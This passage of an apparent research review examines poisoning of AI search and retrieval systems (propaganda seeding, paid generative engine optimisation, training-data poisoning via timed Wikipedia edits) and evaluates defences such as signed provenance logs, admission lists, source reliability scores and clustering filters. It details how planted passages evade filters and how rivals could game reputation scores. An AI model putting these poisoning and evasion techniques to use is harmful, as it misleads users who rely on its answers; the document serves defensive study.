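The answers cited the operation's material through 437 different links, which shows that live search was finding it. But an answer can also repeat a claim that the model learned in training, and a security blogger objects in flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* that the test did not separate the two sources. The blogger also disputes the evidence that the pages were designed for AI. Miller and colleagues found that 98% of the operation's audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, but a standard WordPress plugin applies that setting by default. The same setting appears in the page code of Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), a news article about the report. The setting is therefore weak evidence of such intent, though the operation's purpose as propaganda is not in doubt.

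A broader comparison, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), was more reassuring. It reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

### The trade in AI recommendations

Commercial seeding is easier to prove, because somebody pays for it. Its practitioners call it generative engine optimisation (GEO). In China, an exposé on 15 March 2026, World Consumer Rights Day, revealed that firms were mass-producing promotional articles, fake reviews and invented experts for AI services to retrieve. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) recounts the main example, a smart wristband that did not exist. A company entered it into a GEO program, which wrote promotional articles and published them online,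 and some AI services then recommended it. In another case, articles on small websites rated an obscure liquor above Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous brands, and several AI services put the obscure liquor in their top ten.

Three months later, the newspaper found that the trade had never stopped and that the exposé had made more people aware of it. Sellers had switched to blander terms such as "source management". They test their work by asking an AI service about a product before and after publishing, and consider the job done once the answer mentions the brand. Their customers are often newer or weaker brands that can't afford to advertise on large platforms, along with makers of health products and cosmetics.

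These cases show commercial intent, and some planted products did appear in the answers, but the newspaper gives no failure rate. It reports that fake reviews affected people's choice of coffee machines but not how many people were affected. One media executive told the newspaper that AI companies may collect low-quality promotional articles but give them little weight, and that the sources users see may not be the ones that determined the answer.

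Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 for such a service, and in under half an hour the vendor published 13 posts about an invented research method on five Chinese sites. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This shows that the service can work, but it was a single purchase about a subject nobody else had covered, so it is not evidence that the service usually works.

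The Chinese services differ in how they treat such posts. An official of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek ranks sources in tiers, with government sites and central media at the top and accounts without news credentials marked as high risk. That might explain why DeepSeek cited none of Liu and colleagues' posts, but nobody has tested this.

### Deliberate seeding or missing coverage

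The dispute over why chatbots repeat false claims from the Pravda network began in March 2025, when the rating company NewsGuard reported that they did so in 33% of answers. NewsGuard attributed this to deliberate seeding, often called LLM grooming. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts in April 2025. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

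All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow prompts, which were either NewsGuard's or closely modelled on stories that only Pravda sites carried. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no such links. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful seeding would have produced links across all kinds of prompts, so they attribute the links to a lack of reliable coverage. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation.

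Their evidence gives good reason to doubt the 33% figure as a measure of everyday risk, but it is less useful for separating the two causes. Someone who plants documents for AI systems also has the best chance of success on subjects with little honest coverage, so either theory would predict links only on obscure subjects. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can also create data voids on purpose. Inventing an event creates one automatically, because reliable outlets seldom report that something did not happen, for example that a particular village has not changed hands.

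Attempts to influence AI and missing coverage can easily operate together. Someone may publish a document to influence AI services, which are more likely to retrieve it when little else covers the topic. Liu and colleagues deliberately combined both causes by using invented topics. Missing coverage can also cause harm when nobody is trying to influence AI, because services may retrieve propaganda written for human readers.

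In the Latvian results, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile sources most often on well-documented topics, which doesn't fit a simple shortage of coverage. They attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the services retrieve pages. Reliable pages may be scarce in Russian, or the services may prefer pages in the language of the question even when better ones exist in Latvian. The remedy would be to publish more in Russian in the first case and to change the search in the second. A service could compare these explanations by searching in Latvian and answering in Russian. If the hostile citations mostly disappeared, that would indicate that better pages were already available in Latvian.

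Some people who plant false information say openly that they are doing it. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to feeding false information to AI systems. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies, but one success is little evidence of how often these attempts work.

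### From web pages to training data

Seeded pages can also end up in the data that companies use to train models. One source of that data is Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplied part of CoRAG's pretraining text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 pages a year later. That is a tiny part of an archive with billions of pages, but it could matter more on subjects that few other pages cover. DFRLab expects the pages to skew future models on issues of interest to Russian foreign policy. Developers filter the archive before using it, so the count shows only that the pages are available for training.

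A planted document can enter a training set even if it is online only briefly. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) demonstrates this for Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits quickly, but many datasets use snapshots that Wikipedia makes on a published schedule. An attacker can predict roughly when the snapshot program will reach an article and edit it just beforehand, so the correction comes too late for the stored copy. Carlini and colleagues made no malicious edits themselves, but they conservatively estimated that an attacker could poison about 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way. They suggested copying articles in random order and allowing time for corrections before a snapshot, among other defences.

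### What applies to a closed consortium

The finding about gaps in coverage applies most directly to a closed consortium with known members. A private corpus is likely to have many more gaps than the web, because often only one participant will have documents on a subject. If members write in several languages, the Latvian results suggest checking whether the same question retrieves different evidence in each language.

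Knowing who wrote a document offers limited protection. Most of the hostile-state citations in Latvia were to institutions publishing under their own names, yet the answers seldom mentioned the connection to the state. A reader model could likewise use a manufacturer's brochure with a recorded author and include no warning in its answer. GDI proposes exclusion lists as a partial remedy, but these would be awkward to apply to a partner whose other documents are useful.

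In a closed corpus too, a participant who knows when the coordinator will next copy or re-index the collection can change a document shortly beforehand. But a consortium can update its index as soon as it deletes a bad document, whereas people who delete a web page have to wait for each search service to update its own.

The percentages do not carry over to a consortium, because they depend on the sites each public service prefers, and a consortium chooses its own retriever and sources. The $14 purchase relied on sites where strangers can publish within minutes, and strangers cannot publish to a members-only corpus. That protection disappears if members import web pages, because a planted review would then enter the corpus under a trusted member's name. The coordinator could still trace the upload and ask the member where the page came from, which outside researchers studying AI search can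 rarely do.

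## Checking where documents come from and scoring their sources

A consortium can check who supplied a document in its corpus, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether it is true. Standard cryptography is enough for the first two checks and adds little overhead. For the third, the consortium has to rely on people who review documents before software indexes them, or on a record of how well each source has performed.

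### Signatures, hashes and logs

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, so if a document's hash no longer matches the one recorded when it joined the corpus, someone has altered the document. A digital signature ties a hash to a supplier. The supplier computes the signature with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

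Members also need to know which key belongs to whom. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) describes how sigstore, a system for signing software, handles this. An identity service issues short-lived certificates for keys and records them in a log, so a recipient can check a file without arranging anything with the sender first.

An append-only log can also preserve the order in which documents arrived. Such logs often use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For four documents with hashes h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>4</sub>,

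$$\text{root}=H\big(H(h_1\,\|\,h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3\,\|\,h_4)\big)$$

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two codes together. Altering or removing any document changes the root, so members who kept the old root would notice. To confirm that the third document is in the log, a member needs only its hash, h<sub>4</sub> and H(h<sub>1</sub> ‖ h<sub>2</sub>). In a log of a million documents, about twenty extra hashes are enough.

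*Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026) describes SCITT, an internet standard in which a log operator issues receipts for signed statements. Anyone with a receipt can prove that the signer made the statement, even if the signer later denies it. If a consortium's coordinator indexes only logged versions, a participant who changes a document just before re-indexing has to leave a signed record of the change.

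These checks apply to whole files, but a reader model receives passages. A signature on a guideline doesn't by itself cover a passage cut from it or the vector computed from that passage. *VectorSmuggle* extends signing to stored vectors. This requires a fixed way of writing decimal numbers as bytes, because the same vector saved in two formats would have different hashes.

In *TrustRAG*, Liu, Che and Li (2026) describe two systems that check retrieval. Proof-Carrying Answers attaches a signature and a Merkle proof to each retrieved passage, and withholds any claim whose supporting passages fail the check. VeriRAG lets the owner of a private collection prove that the passages it returned are the real search results from a collection it had committed to earlier, without revealing the rest. For 37 gigabytes of data, producing the proof took 96 seconds and checking it took 3. In a federation,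 VeriRAG would stop a dishonest owner from answering a search with a passage written for that search, but not from planting the passage before committing to the collection.

### A signed falsehood and an unsigned truth

Suppose a manufacturer signs a brochure that overstates a product's battery life. A valid signature, a matching hash and a correct log entry establish only that the manufacturer published the figure. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) states, "Validated provenance does not prove content is true." *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the same point about C2PA, a standard for signed records of where media files come from, and notes that legitimate organisations can sign misleading statements.

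*RAGShield* (2026) gives a short proof, for government documents, that a provenance check does not stop an insider with a valid key. The insider changes a number and signs the altered document, the check accepts it, and the attack succeeds as often as it would without any check. *Civilizational Metamaterials* argues that a corrupt institution with perfect signatures is more dangerous than a trustworthy one with weak signatures, because people mistake the valid signature for a reason to believe the content. The same could happen with a reader model if its prompt labelled signed passages as "verified". The signature on the brochure is still useful once someone discovers the error, because the coordinator then knows whose other documents to re-examine.

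Suppose a nurse uploads the text of a genuine recall notice for an infusion pump, copied from an email with no signature or letterhead. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that missing credentials leave a file's origin unresolved and are not evidence of forgery. A rule that admits only signed documents would exclude the notice, and if no other document mentions the recall, every model using the corpus would keep describing the pump as safe. A better rule would hold the notice while someone looks for the manufacturer's original.

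### Approval before indexing

Researchers have paid little attention to defending the point where documents enter a corpus. In their survey of RAG security, Xu and colleagues count 42 attack papers that start by inserting content, but only 4 defence papers that act mainly at that stage. Two of the four, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, concern admission or provenance. The other two trace a wrong answer back to the documents responsible. The count stops at the end of April 2026, so it leaves out some recent work.

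The simplest admission rule is to accept only documents whose hashes are on an approved list. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested such a list on a system that answers questions about UK building rules. Planting five passages per question made the system give the attacker's answer to 33 of 150 questions. Blocking text from documents that were not on the list protected the system with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. A different defence, which checked each answer against its cited evidence, succeeded largely by refusing to answer 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions.

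The list does not check what documents contain, so it treats a genuine but unregistered amendment the same as a planted one. In He's test, leaving a real amendment off the list did not measurably reduce accuracy, but only because the filter did not fully block it. The system had also built a graph of facts from the documents, and the amendment's wording reached the reader through the graph's descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured. Planted text got through the same way.

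He therefore recommends enforcing admission rules before indexing, when software has not yet copied a document's contents elsewhere. This is even more important in joint training, where a document can affect the model before anyone removes it.

Software that judges documents only by their content can miss most coordinated attacks. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, studied coordinated groups of planted documents that resemble an honest upload on a narrow subject. Their best classifier caught 4.2% of the attacks when set to reject 1% of honest uploads. They argue that no filter can do much better if it sees only the documents and a set of reference questions. Identity and provenance checks are not subject to this limit because they use other information. Open collections often lack the infrastructure for such checks, but a consortium with known members already has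 much of it.

*D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) gives each subject its own database and a community of experts who decide what enters it. A member proposes new information along with its sources, the others check the information against the sources, and the information enters the database if at least 70% of the members approve. A blockchain, a log that many computers maintain jointly so that none can rewrite it alone, stores hashes of the information and the sources. Proposals and votes are anonymous.

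In a group of eight, 70% means six votes, so any three members can block a document. Three manufacturers could keep out an accurate comparison of their products. Voting also works poorly for local practice. Hospital B's pneumonia guideline, for example, might never get six votes if most members follow hospital A's practice. Anonymity also prevents the community from finding out who proposed a document that turns out to be false and checking that member's other contributions.

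Andersen and colleagues measured speed, but not how many false documents the experts would catch. The cryptography for a proposal and vote took less than 0.6 seconds with up to 100 members, not counting the time experts spend reading, which would probably take longer. A separate procedure, in which many computers retrieve and rank documents for each question, took 2 minutes with 20 computers and 5 minutes with 100. Those times are totals for work that the computers could do simultaneously. Andersen and colleagues leave the problem of establishing what is true to future research.

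In the TrustRAG of Liu and colleagues, experts grade documents instead of accepting or rejecting them. (Another group's defence has the same name.) Each expert gives a document a secret score from 0 to 10 before the system uses it. The document's credibility, w, and its ranking score for a question are

$$w=\frac{S}{10\,n},\qquad \text{score}=\alpha\cdot\text{similarity}+\beta\cdot w$$

where S is the sum of the experts' scores, n is the number of experts, and α and β set how much similarity and credibility count. If n includes every registered expert, as the definition suggests, an abstention has the same effect as a zero. A mediocre document that gets a 6 from all eight experts has a credibility of 0.60. A specialised one that gets a 9 from the five experts who understand it, while the other three abstain, has only 0.56.

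The cryptography stops a registered expert from voting twice and lets anyone recompute the ranking. With the faster of two methods, proving that a vote was valid took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds, and tallying 100 votes took about 1.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues did not test whether experts gave poisoned documents lower scores. They state that a high score means experts endorsed a document, not that it is true, and they assume that the number of corrupt experts stays below a threshold. That assumption fails if one party registers under enough identities to reach the threshold, which is a Sybil attack.

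### Quarantine and exclusion lists

Reviews take time, and a coordinator has to decide whether models may use a document in the meantime. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, compared four policies on a collection of 600 newsgroup posts. They planted six passages while the checking program was badly behind, then counted how often searches retrieved a planted passage. These are medians over five runs:

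| Policy for new documents | Planted passages retrieved |
|---|---|
| Show immediately and never check | 49 |
| Show immediately and check when possible | 34 |
| Show immediately, but hide after one second unless approved | 7 |
| Check before showing | 0 |

The comparison assumed a checker that made no mistakes. Checking first delayed clean documents by 6.3 seconds. With the one-second deadline, clean documents appeared almost instantly, but all of them then disappeared, typically for about 5 seconds, before the checker reached them. If human reviewers did the checking, these delays could last days. Most consortia can wait that long for a new guideline, and joint training happens in rounds, so checking first seems the better default. Urgent safety notices would need a faster route.

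A realistic checker did much worse. It caught 125 of 128 planted passages of the kind it was designed to catch but only 4 of 64 of another kind, and it wrongly refused 65 of 320 clean documents. Quarantine can't help once the checker has approved a bad passage. When Xu and colleagues replayed its decisions on 300 new documents, it approved 38 planted passages, and all 38 were still visible at the end.

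Good records make later clean-up more precise. In a separate test, removing everything from the affected source caught all the poison, but the collateral removal of clean content was about 83%. Removing only the affected upload batches lowered this to 43%, and removing individual items lowered it to zero. The narrower options are safe only if the coordinator knows exactly which items are bad.

An exclusion list blocks a source in advance. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude, using questions from its study of data voids. The list reduced the number of answers in which the sites appeared from 30 of 34 to one. However, a similar number of answers agreed with the claim in both conditions (10 and 13), and the sample was too small to show a difference. Blocking a site doesn't supply the missing accurate coverage, and other sites may repeat the same claim. DFRLab points out that blocking also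 comes too late for pages already in a model's training data.

### Scoring sources by the answers they support

A system can also judge sources by their results. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, dRAG (unrelated to D-RAG). Each owner keeps its own documents, and each source i has a reliability score R<sub>i</sub> and a usefulness score U<sub>i</sub>, both starting at 10. In the main experiments, the system selected five of six sources for each question, favouring those with higher usefulness scores. It fetched three documents from each, ranked all fifteen and gave the top two to the reader model.

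After the reader answers, dRAG estimates how much each document contributed. If it doesn't have the correct answer, it scores each sentence x in document d with

$$f(x)=\text{average over }s\text{ of }\;\big[F(s\text{ with }x\text{ added})-F(s)\big]$$

Here s is a random selection of the document's other sentences, and F(s) measures how closely the answer based on s resembles the answer based on the whole document. A sentence scores highly if adding it to s moves the answer closer to the whole-document answer. The document's contribution, f(d), is the average of its sentences' scores. These scores measure only influence, so a false sentence that determines the answer can score as highly as a true one.

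If the correct answer y* is available, dRAG can instead measure how much a sentence reduces uncertainty about it:

$$f(x)=H(y^*\mid q)-H(y^*\mid q,x)$$

In this formula, q is the question and H is the uncertainty estimated by a separately trained model. The document's contribution is the score of its best sentence.

The system adjusts the source's reliability according to whether the reader's answer was correct:

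$$R_i^{\text{new}}=R_i^{\text{old}}+v\,f(d)$$

where v is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

Usefulness rises by f(d) if the answer is based on the retrieved documents. If the reader ignores them, usefulness falls by f(d) and reliability stays the same. These updates depend on whatever questions users ask, whereas the reputation formula suggested for CoRAG depends on the contributor's own questions.

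Reliability then affects the ranking for later questions:

$$\text{final score}=(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{relevance}+\alpha\cdot\sigma(R_i)$$

The function σ rescales reliability so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and α sets how much it counts.

Lu and colleagues report sentence scores for the question "Who got the first Nobel prize in physics?" The first sentence of a retrieved document names Wilhelm Röntgen and scores 0.3626, and the next two, about other laureates, score 0. If the document contained only those three sentences, its contribution would be 0.3626 / 3, or about 0.12. A correct answer would raise the source's reliability from 10 to 10.12, and a wrong one would lower it to 9.88.

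That small change can strongly affect the ranking. If every other source is still at 10 and σ compares all the sources, the source at 10.12 now has a rescaled reliability of 1 and the others have 0. With α at 0.5, a document from that source with a relevance of 0.5 scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, while a document from another source with a relevance of 0.9 scores 0.45. Until the scores spread out, rankings may therefore depend heavily on which source happens to answer first.

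### The test with six sources

Lu and colleagues tested dRAG on Natural Questions with two small Llama models and six sources, whose corruption ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. In one setting, all the sources held the same documents, and random words replaced words that mattered for the answers. In the other, each source held different documents, some of them corrupted. The central system in the comparison searched the same material without reliability scores. The table gives accuracy in percent after 500 warm-up questions:

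| Model and setting | Central system | dRAG, first contribution formula | dRAG, second contribution formula | Central system with clean documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, same documents | 30.6 | 42.7 | 49.9 | 44.2 |
| 3 billion, different documents | 28.7 | 30.6 | 29.9 | 44.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, same documents | 37.4 | 46.6 | 43.3 | 49.0 |
| 8 billion, different documents | 34.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 49.0 |

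The paper's headline gain of 10.7% matches the first formula's average improvement in percentage points when all sources held the same documents. In that setting, dRAG could switch to the cleanest source without losing any information. In a similar run with the larger model, the cleanest source's share of the documents used rose from about 40% in the first hundred questions to more than 80% later.

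When the sources held different documents, the gain was only 1 to 3 points, because the most reliable source often lacked the document the question needed. Organisations usually pool documents because each has some that the others lack, so the smaller gain is probably more realistic for a shared corpus.

The smaller model reached 49.9% with dRAG, higher than the 44.2% for the central system with clean documents, which Lu and colleagues treat as an upper bound. Choosing better sources can't explain this, since the best source was no cleaner than the clean collection, so something else in the set-up must account for part of the difference.

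The corruption was also random, so a bad source was bad on every subject and its errors didn't support any particular false answer. The results are therefore evidence about careless sources, but not about sources that deliberately give false information on selected subjects.

### When the score misleads

A manufacturer might supply 250 helpful documents, each contributing 0.12 to a correct answer, and so raise its reliability from 10 to 40, the highest of any source. It could then add one document that falsely denies a product recall. With α at 0.5 and a relevance of 0.6, that document scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. An honest document with a relevance of 0.9, from a source whose rescaled reliability is 0.2, scores only 0.55. If a user reports the false answer, the manufacturer's reliability falls by about 0.12, the amount it gained from one good answer. If nobody notices, its reliability may even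 rise. Some provable defences also use reliability weights, but dRAG has no certificate limiting the damage a trusted source can do.

User feedback can be false as well. Let a be the share of correct answers among those that use a source's documents, and let φ be the share of verdicts that users reverse. If each document contributes about the same amount f, the average change in reliability per answer is

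$$f\,(2a-1)(1-2\varphi)$$

A source with 90% correct answers gains 0.8f per answer when all feedback is honest, 0.4f when users reverse a quarter of the verdicts at random, and nothing when they reverse half. A rival can do more damage by targeting one source. A thousand false complaints at 0.12 points each would lower the source's score by 120 points. At the 2.6 cents Lu and colleagues report for a single update, recording them would cost about $26. In a consortium of competing firms, the users who give feedback may well be the source's rivals.

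The blockchain does not prevent this. Before dRAG records new scores, each source involved signs a digest of the question and the current scores, and a program on the blockchain checks those signatures. Anyone can later trace a score change back to a question and see whether somebody tampered with the record. But the program doesn't recalculate the contributions or check whether the user's verdict was honest.

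An honest new source can get stuck with a low reliability score. Suppose five established sources each have reliability and usefulness scores of 40, and a sixth joins with 10 for both. If dRAG selects five different sources in proportion to usefulness, it leaves out the newcomer on about 59% of questions. When it includes the newcomer, the rescaled reliability is 0 for the newcomer and 1 for everyone else. With α at 0.5, even a perfectly relevant document from the newcomer scores only 0.5, so any document of non-zero relevance from an established source outranks it. The newcomer's reliability then never changes, because dRAG updates only the sources whose documents reach the reader.

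Lowering α to 0.2 would help, because the perfectly relevant document would then beat any established source's document with a relevance below 0.75. The coordinator could also reserve a place for sources with short records. Giving new sources a higher starting score would be riskier in an open system, because a source with a bad record could return under a new name, but a consortium that verifies its members can prevent that.

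The update can also lower an honest source's reliability because of another source's error. Suppose the reader receives a correct document from a hospital and a planted one from someone else, and follows the planted one. The answer is wrong, so both sources lose reliability. The first contribution formula scores each document separately and doesn't identify which one the reader followed. If the hospital's document is concise and contributes 0.3, while the planted one is padded and contributes 0.1, the hospital loses three times as much reliability as the other source.

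The second formula can make this worse. A document that points clearly to the correct answer has a high contribution, so its source loses the most reliability when the reader gets the answer wrong. A document that points away from the correct answer can have a negative contribution, and subtracting it raises the source's reliability. In the Nobel example, the second formula gave the sentence about another laureate a contribution of −1.224. Taken literally, the update rule would add 1.224 to the reliability of a source that supplied only that sentence when the reader answered incorrectly.

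The system could score sources more fairly by running the reader again without each document in turn. If the answer became correct only when the planted document was missing, the system could penalise that document's source and leave the hospital's score unchanged. With two documents per question, this would take two extra runs for each wrong answer.

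## Filtering out suspicious documents

A participant with a good record can still add a bad document, and a large corpus may hold more text than anyone can review. Content filters check each passage for signs that somebody wrote it to mislead a model, regardless of who supplied it. Most run after retrieval and before the model reads the passages, so they check only the passages retrieved for one question.

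### What filters look for

Strange wording is one sign. Some attackers swap words in a passage until the retriever ranks it highly, which can leave near-gibberish. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>N</sub> are the tokens of the passage, and p is the probability the model gives each token based on those before it. A filter can reject passages whose perplexity is above a cut-off, but this doesn't work when the attacker uses a language model to write the passage. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Zou and colleagues in which a perplexity detector scored 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores below 0.5 mean the planted passages were usually more predictable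 than the genuine ones.

Repetition is another sign, because an attacker who wants to fill the top-k needs several passages with the same claim. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, so it removed none of Zou and colleagues' passages, which a language model had written separately. Comparing vectors can also find near-copies.

Many published attacks include the question in the passage to get it retrieved. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, tested a filter that rejects any passage with a stretch of text that closely matches the question. With this filter in place, each of the three older attacks they tried succeeded on at most 12% of questions.

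Clustering is a way to look for subtler repetition. The vectors of five passages written to support one false answer should lie closer together than those of five passages that different people wrote for different reasons.

The last common sign is conflict, because a false claim should contradict accurate passages or what the model learned in training. A filter can therefore compare passages with one another or with the answer the model gives without any documents.

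### How GuardRAG removes a cluster

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, examined 900 cases covering three attacks and three question sets. In 896 of them, the planted passages were closer to one another, on average, than to the honest passages retrieved with them. In 862, a clustering program put all the planted passages in the same group. GuardRAG uses this pattern in four steps:

1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five. If two have almost identical vectors (a cosine similarity of at least 0.98), it drops the lower-ranked one.
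2. It measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest gap between consecutive values. The midpoint of that gap becomes the threshold for merging passages. If the midpoint is above 0.702, which is 80% of the average distance between honest passages retrieved for the same question, GuardRAG merges nothing.
3. It merges the closest passages into clusters and stops when the average distance between clusters exceeds the threshold.
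4. It scores every cluster of three or more passages and removes the one with the highest score.

The score of a cluster C is

$$S(C)=\cos(q,\mu)\times\log(|C|+1)\times\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

where q is the question's vector, μ is the centre of the cluster, |C| is the number of passages in it and σ is their average distance from the centre. A cluster scores highly if it is relevant, large and tight.

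One test question was about an award that the footballer Peter Schmeichel won in 1992. Five of the ten retrieved passages were planted, and their nearest-neighbour distances ranged from 0.319 to 0.362. The other five ranged from 0.611 to 0.951. GuardRAG set its threshold at 0.486, in the largest gap, between 0.362 and 0.611. The planted passages formed a single cluster, which GuardRAG removed, and the reader model then answered correctly.

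Another question asked which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. The threshold came out at 0.697, just under the limit, and nine of the ten passages merged. Five of these were planted and four gave the correct county. GuardRAG removed all nine and left only a page of apartment listings. The reader still answered correctly, presumably from its training, so the accuracy score does not reflect the loss of the four correct passages. With a private corpus, the reader would often lack that knowledge.

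GuardRAG's minimum cluster size also means it can miss attacks that use very few passages. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG need only one passage per question, and InceptionRAG needs two. GuardRAG would leave these in place unless they happened to fall into a cluster with honest ones. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method weakens when the retriever returns only a few planted passages.

They also tested two attacks designed to break up the cluster. The first split the five planted passages into groups of three and two, but GuardRAG still removed 99% of them. It removes only one cluster per question, so the five passages must nearly always have ended up in the same cluster, and this attack barely tested the weakness. In the second, the attacker wrote 15 candidate passages and used feedback from the filter to choose five that were more spread out. This attack succeeded on 23% of questions with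 GuardRAG and 77% without it.

### Filters that combine several signs

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called RAGuard. It retrieves 15 passages instead of 5. It splits each passage into two parts because attackers often join text that gets a passage retrieved to text that states the false claim. It rejects a passage if either part has unusually high perplexity, if the difference between the two parts' perplexities is unusually large, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question. The cut-offs come from 1,000 passages picked at random from the corpus.

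Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, use three checks on the top 50 passages. The first sorts the passages into three clusters, using a different vector model from the retriever's, and keeps only the largest cluster. The second rejects passages whose first 20 tokens closely match the question. The third has a language model answer the question from memory and rejects passages that clearly contradict its answer. The third check is slow, so the default set-up uses it only when the first two disagree.

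TriShieldRAG, a system by Mohanty and colleagues, first screens each document for repetitive wording and signs that it was planted, such as a copy of the question. It then gives each retrieved passage a trust score based on its source, its relevance and how much its wording overlaps with that of the other passages. Finally, three language models answer from the remaining passages, and the system takes the majority answer.

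The table gives results on Natural Questions before and after each filter, except for GuardRAG's last result, which is on HotpotQA. The systems used different readers and numbers of passages, so the rows can't be used to rank them.

| Filter | Attack success | Correct answers under attack | Attack success when the attacker knows of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardRAG (Jiao and colleagues) | 80% → 2% | 27% → 86% | 77% → 23% |
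| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | Not reported | 0% → 99.9% | Not reported |
| TRIS (Munir and colleagues) | 67% → 3% | 33% → 74% | 45% → 15% |
| TriShieldRAG (Mohanty and colleagues) | 79% → 1% | Not reported | 56% → 62% |

With no attack, the reader in the TRIS experiment answered 76% of the Natural Questions items correctly, so the filter restored almost all the lost accuracy. It restored less on HotpotQA, where the attack cut accuracy from 74% to 13% and the filter raised it to 58%.

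TRIS and TriShieldRAG worked mostly because attackers copied the question. In TRIS, the check on the first 20 tokens lowered attack success from 67% to 4% by itself. When an attacker who knew how TRIS worked, but not its exact settings, paraphrased the question instead, that check removed almost nothing, and the planted passages still ranked nearly as high. Attack success was then 45% without a filter, 32% with the first two checks and 15% with all three. The third check added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Munir and colleagues also tested passages tuned with the retriever's parameters, which every CoRAG participant has. Attack success was 53% with the first two checks and 28% with the first and third.

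TriShieldRAG failed to stop a modified attack. In the original attack, all 500 planted documents scored exactly 0.5 on its first screen, the cut-off for rejection. Mohanty and colleagues then removed the copied question and gave each document an ordinary title, and the screen let all 500 through. The later stages made results slightly worse on Natural Questions and no better on HotpotQA (86% without the filter and 85% with it). Planted passages share more words with one another than genuine ones do, so they received higher trust scores. When the three models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted passages, which were the genuine ones, and asked the models again. The trust score failed even though the experiment gave it a label identifying the planted documents, which a real system would not have.

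Cheng and colleagues report much better results. RAGuard caught 92% to 97% of PoisonedRAG's passages on five collections, and accuracy stayed at 97% or more when GPT-4 or human writers reworded the poison. But those writers only made the passages sound natural and did not tune them against the filter's measurements. There are other reasons for caution:

- The reader answered at least 99.8% of questions correctly with RAGuard and no attack. Munir and colleagues used a version of the same model, GPT-3.5, and got 74% to 82% on clean versions of three of the same collections. The two groups must have chosen or scored their questions differently.
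- Taken literally, the similarity rule would reject nearly everything. It compares retrieved passages with random ones, and the 15 best matches among millions will almost always be far more similar to the question than a random passage is. The experiment must have used some other cut-off.
- Cheng and colleagues prove a minimum accuracy for the system, but with five passages their formula never guarantees more than about 3%.

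### Planted passages that look ordinary

Jung and colleagues designed an attack, CamoDocs, that avoids two of the signs. Its passages don't copy the question, and they mix the false claim with harmless text on the subject, altered so that the passages' vectors lie farther apart. They planted ten such passages per question and tested seven defences with three open models. Averaged over the defences, the attack succeeded on 61% to 63% of HotpotQA questions, 32% to 35% of Natural Questions items and about 25% of MS-MARCO questions. On HotpotQA, it averaged 62% against GPT-5.4 mini and 55% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

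TrustRAG, by Zhou and colleagues, was the best of the seven defences. It is unrelated to the expert-scoring system of the same name. It removes tight clusters of retrieved passages, then compares the rest with information the model generates without retrieval. With Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA, the attack's success rate against TrustRAG was 12%, rising to 29% after Jung and colleagues spread the poisoned passages out.

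TrustRAG can greatly reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. Jung and colleagues tested it without an attack on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model could have learned in training. TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%, close to the 3% the model scored with no documents. On HotpotQA it removed only 13% of the passages, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The model could answer 37% of the HotpotQA questions from memory, which hid some of the damage. A consortium's private records are more like NeoQA than HotpotQA, so tests on famous facts probably underestimate how much accuracy the consortium would lose by using a filter.

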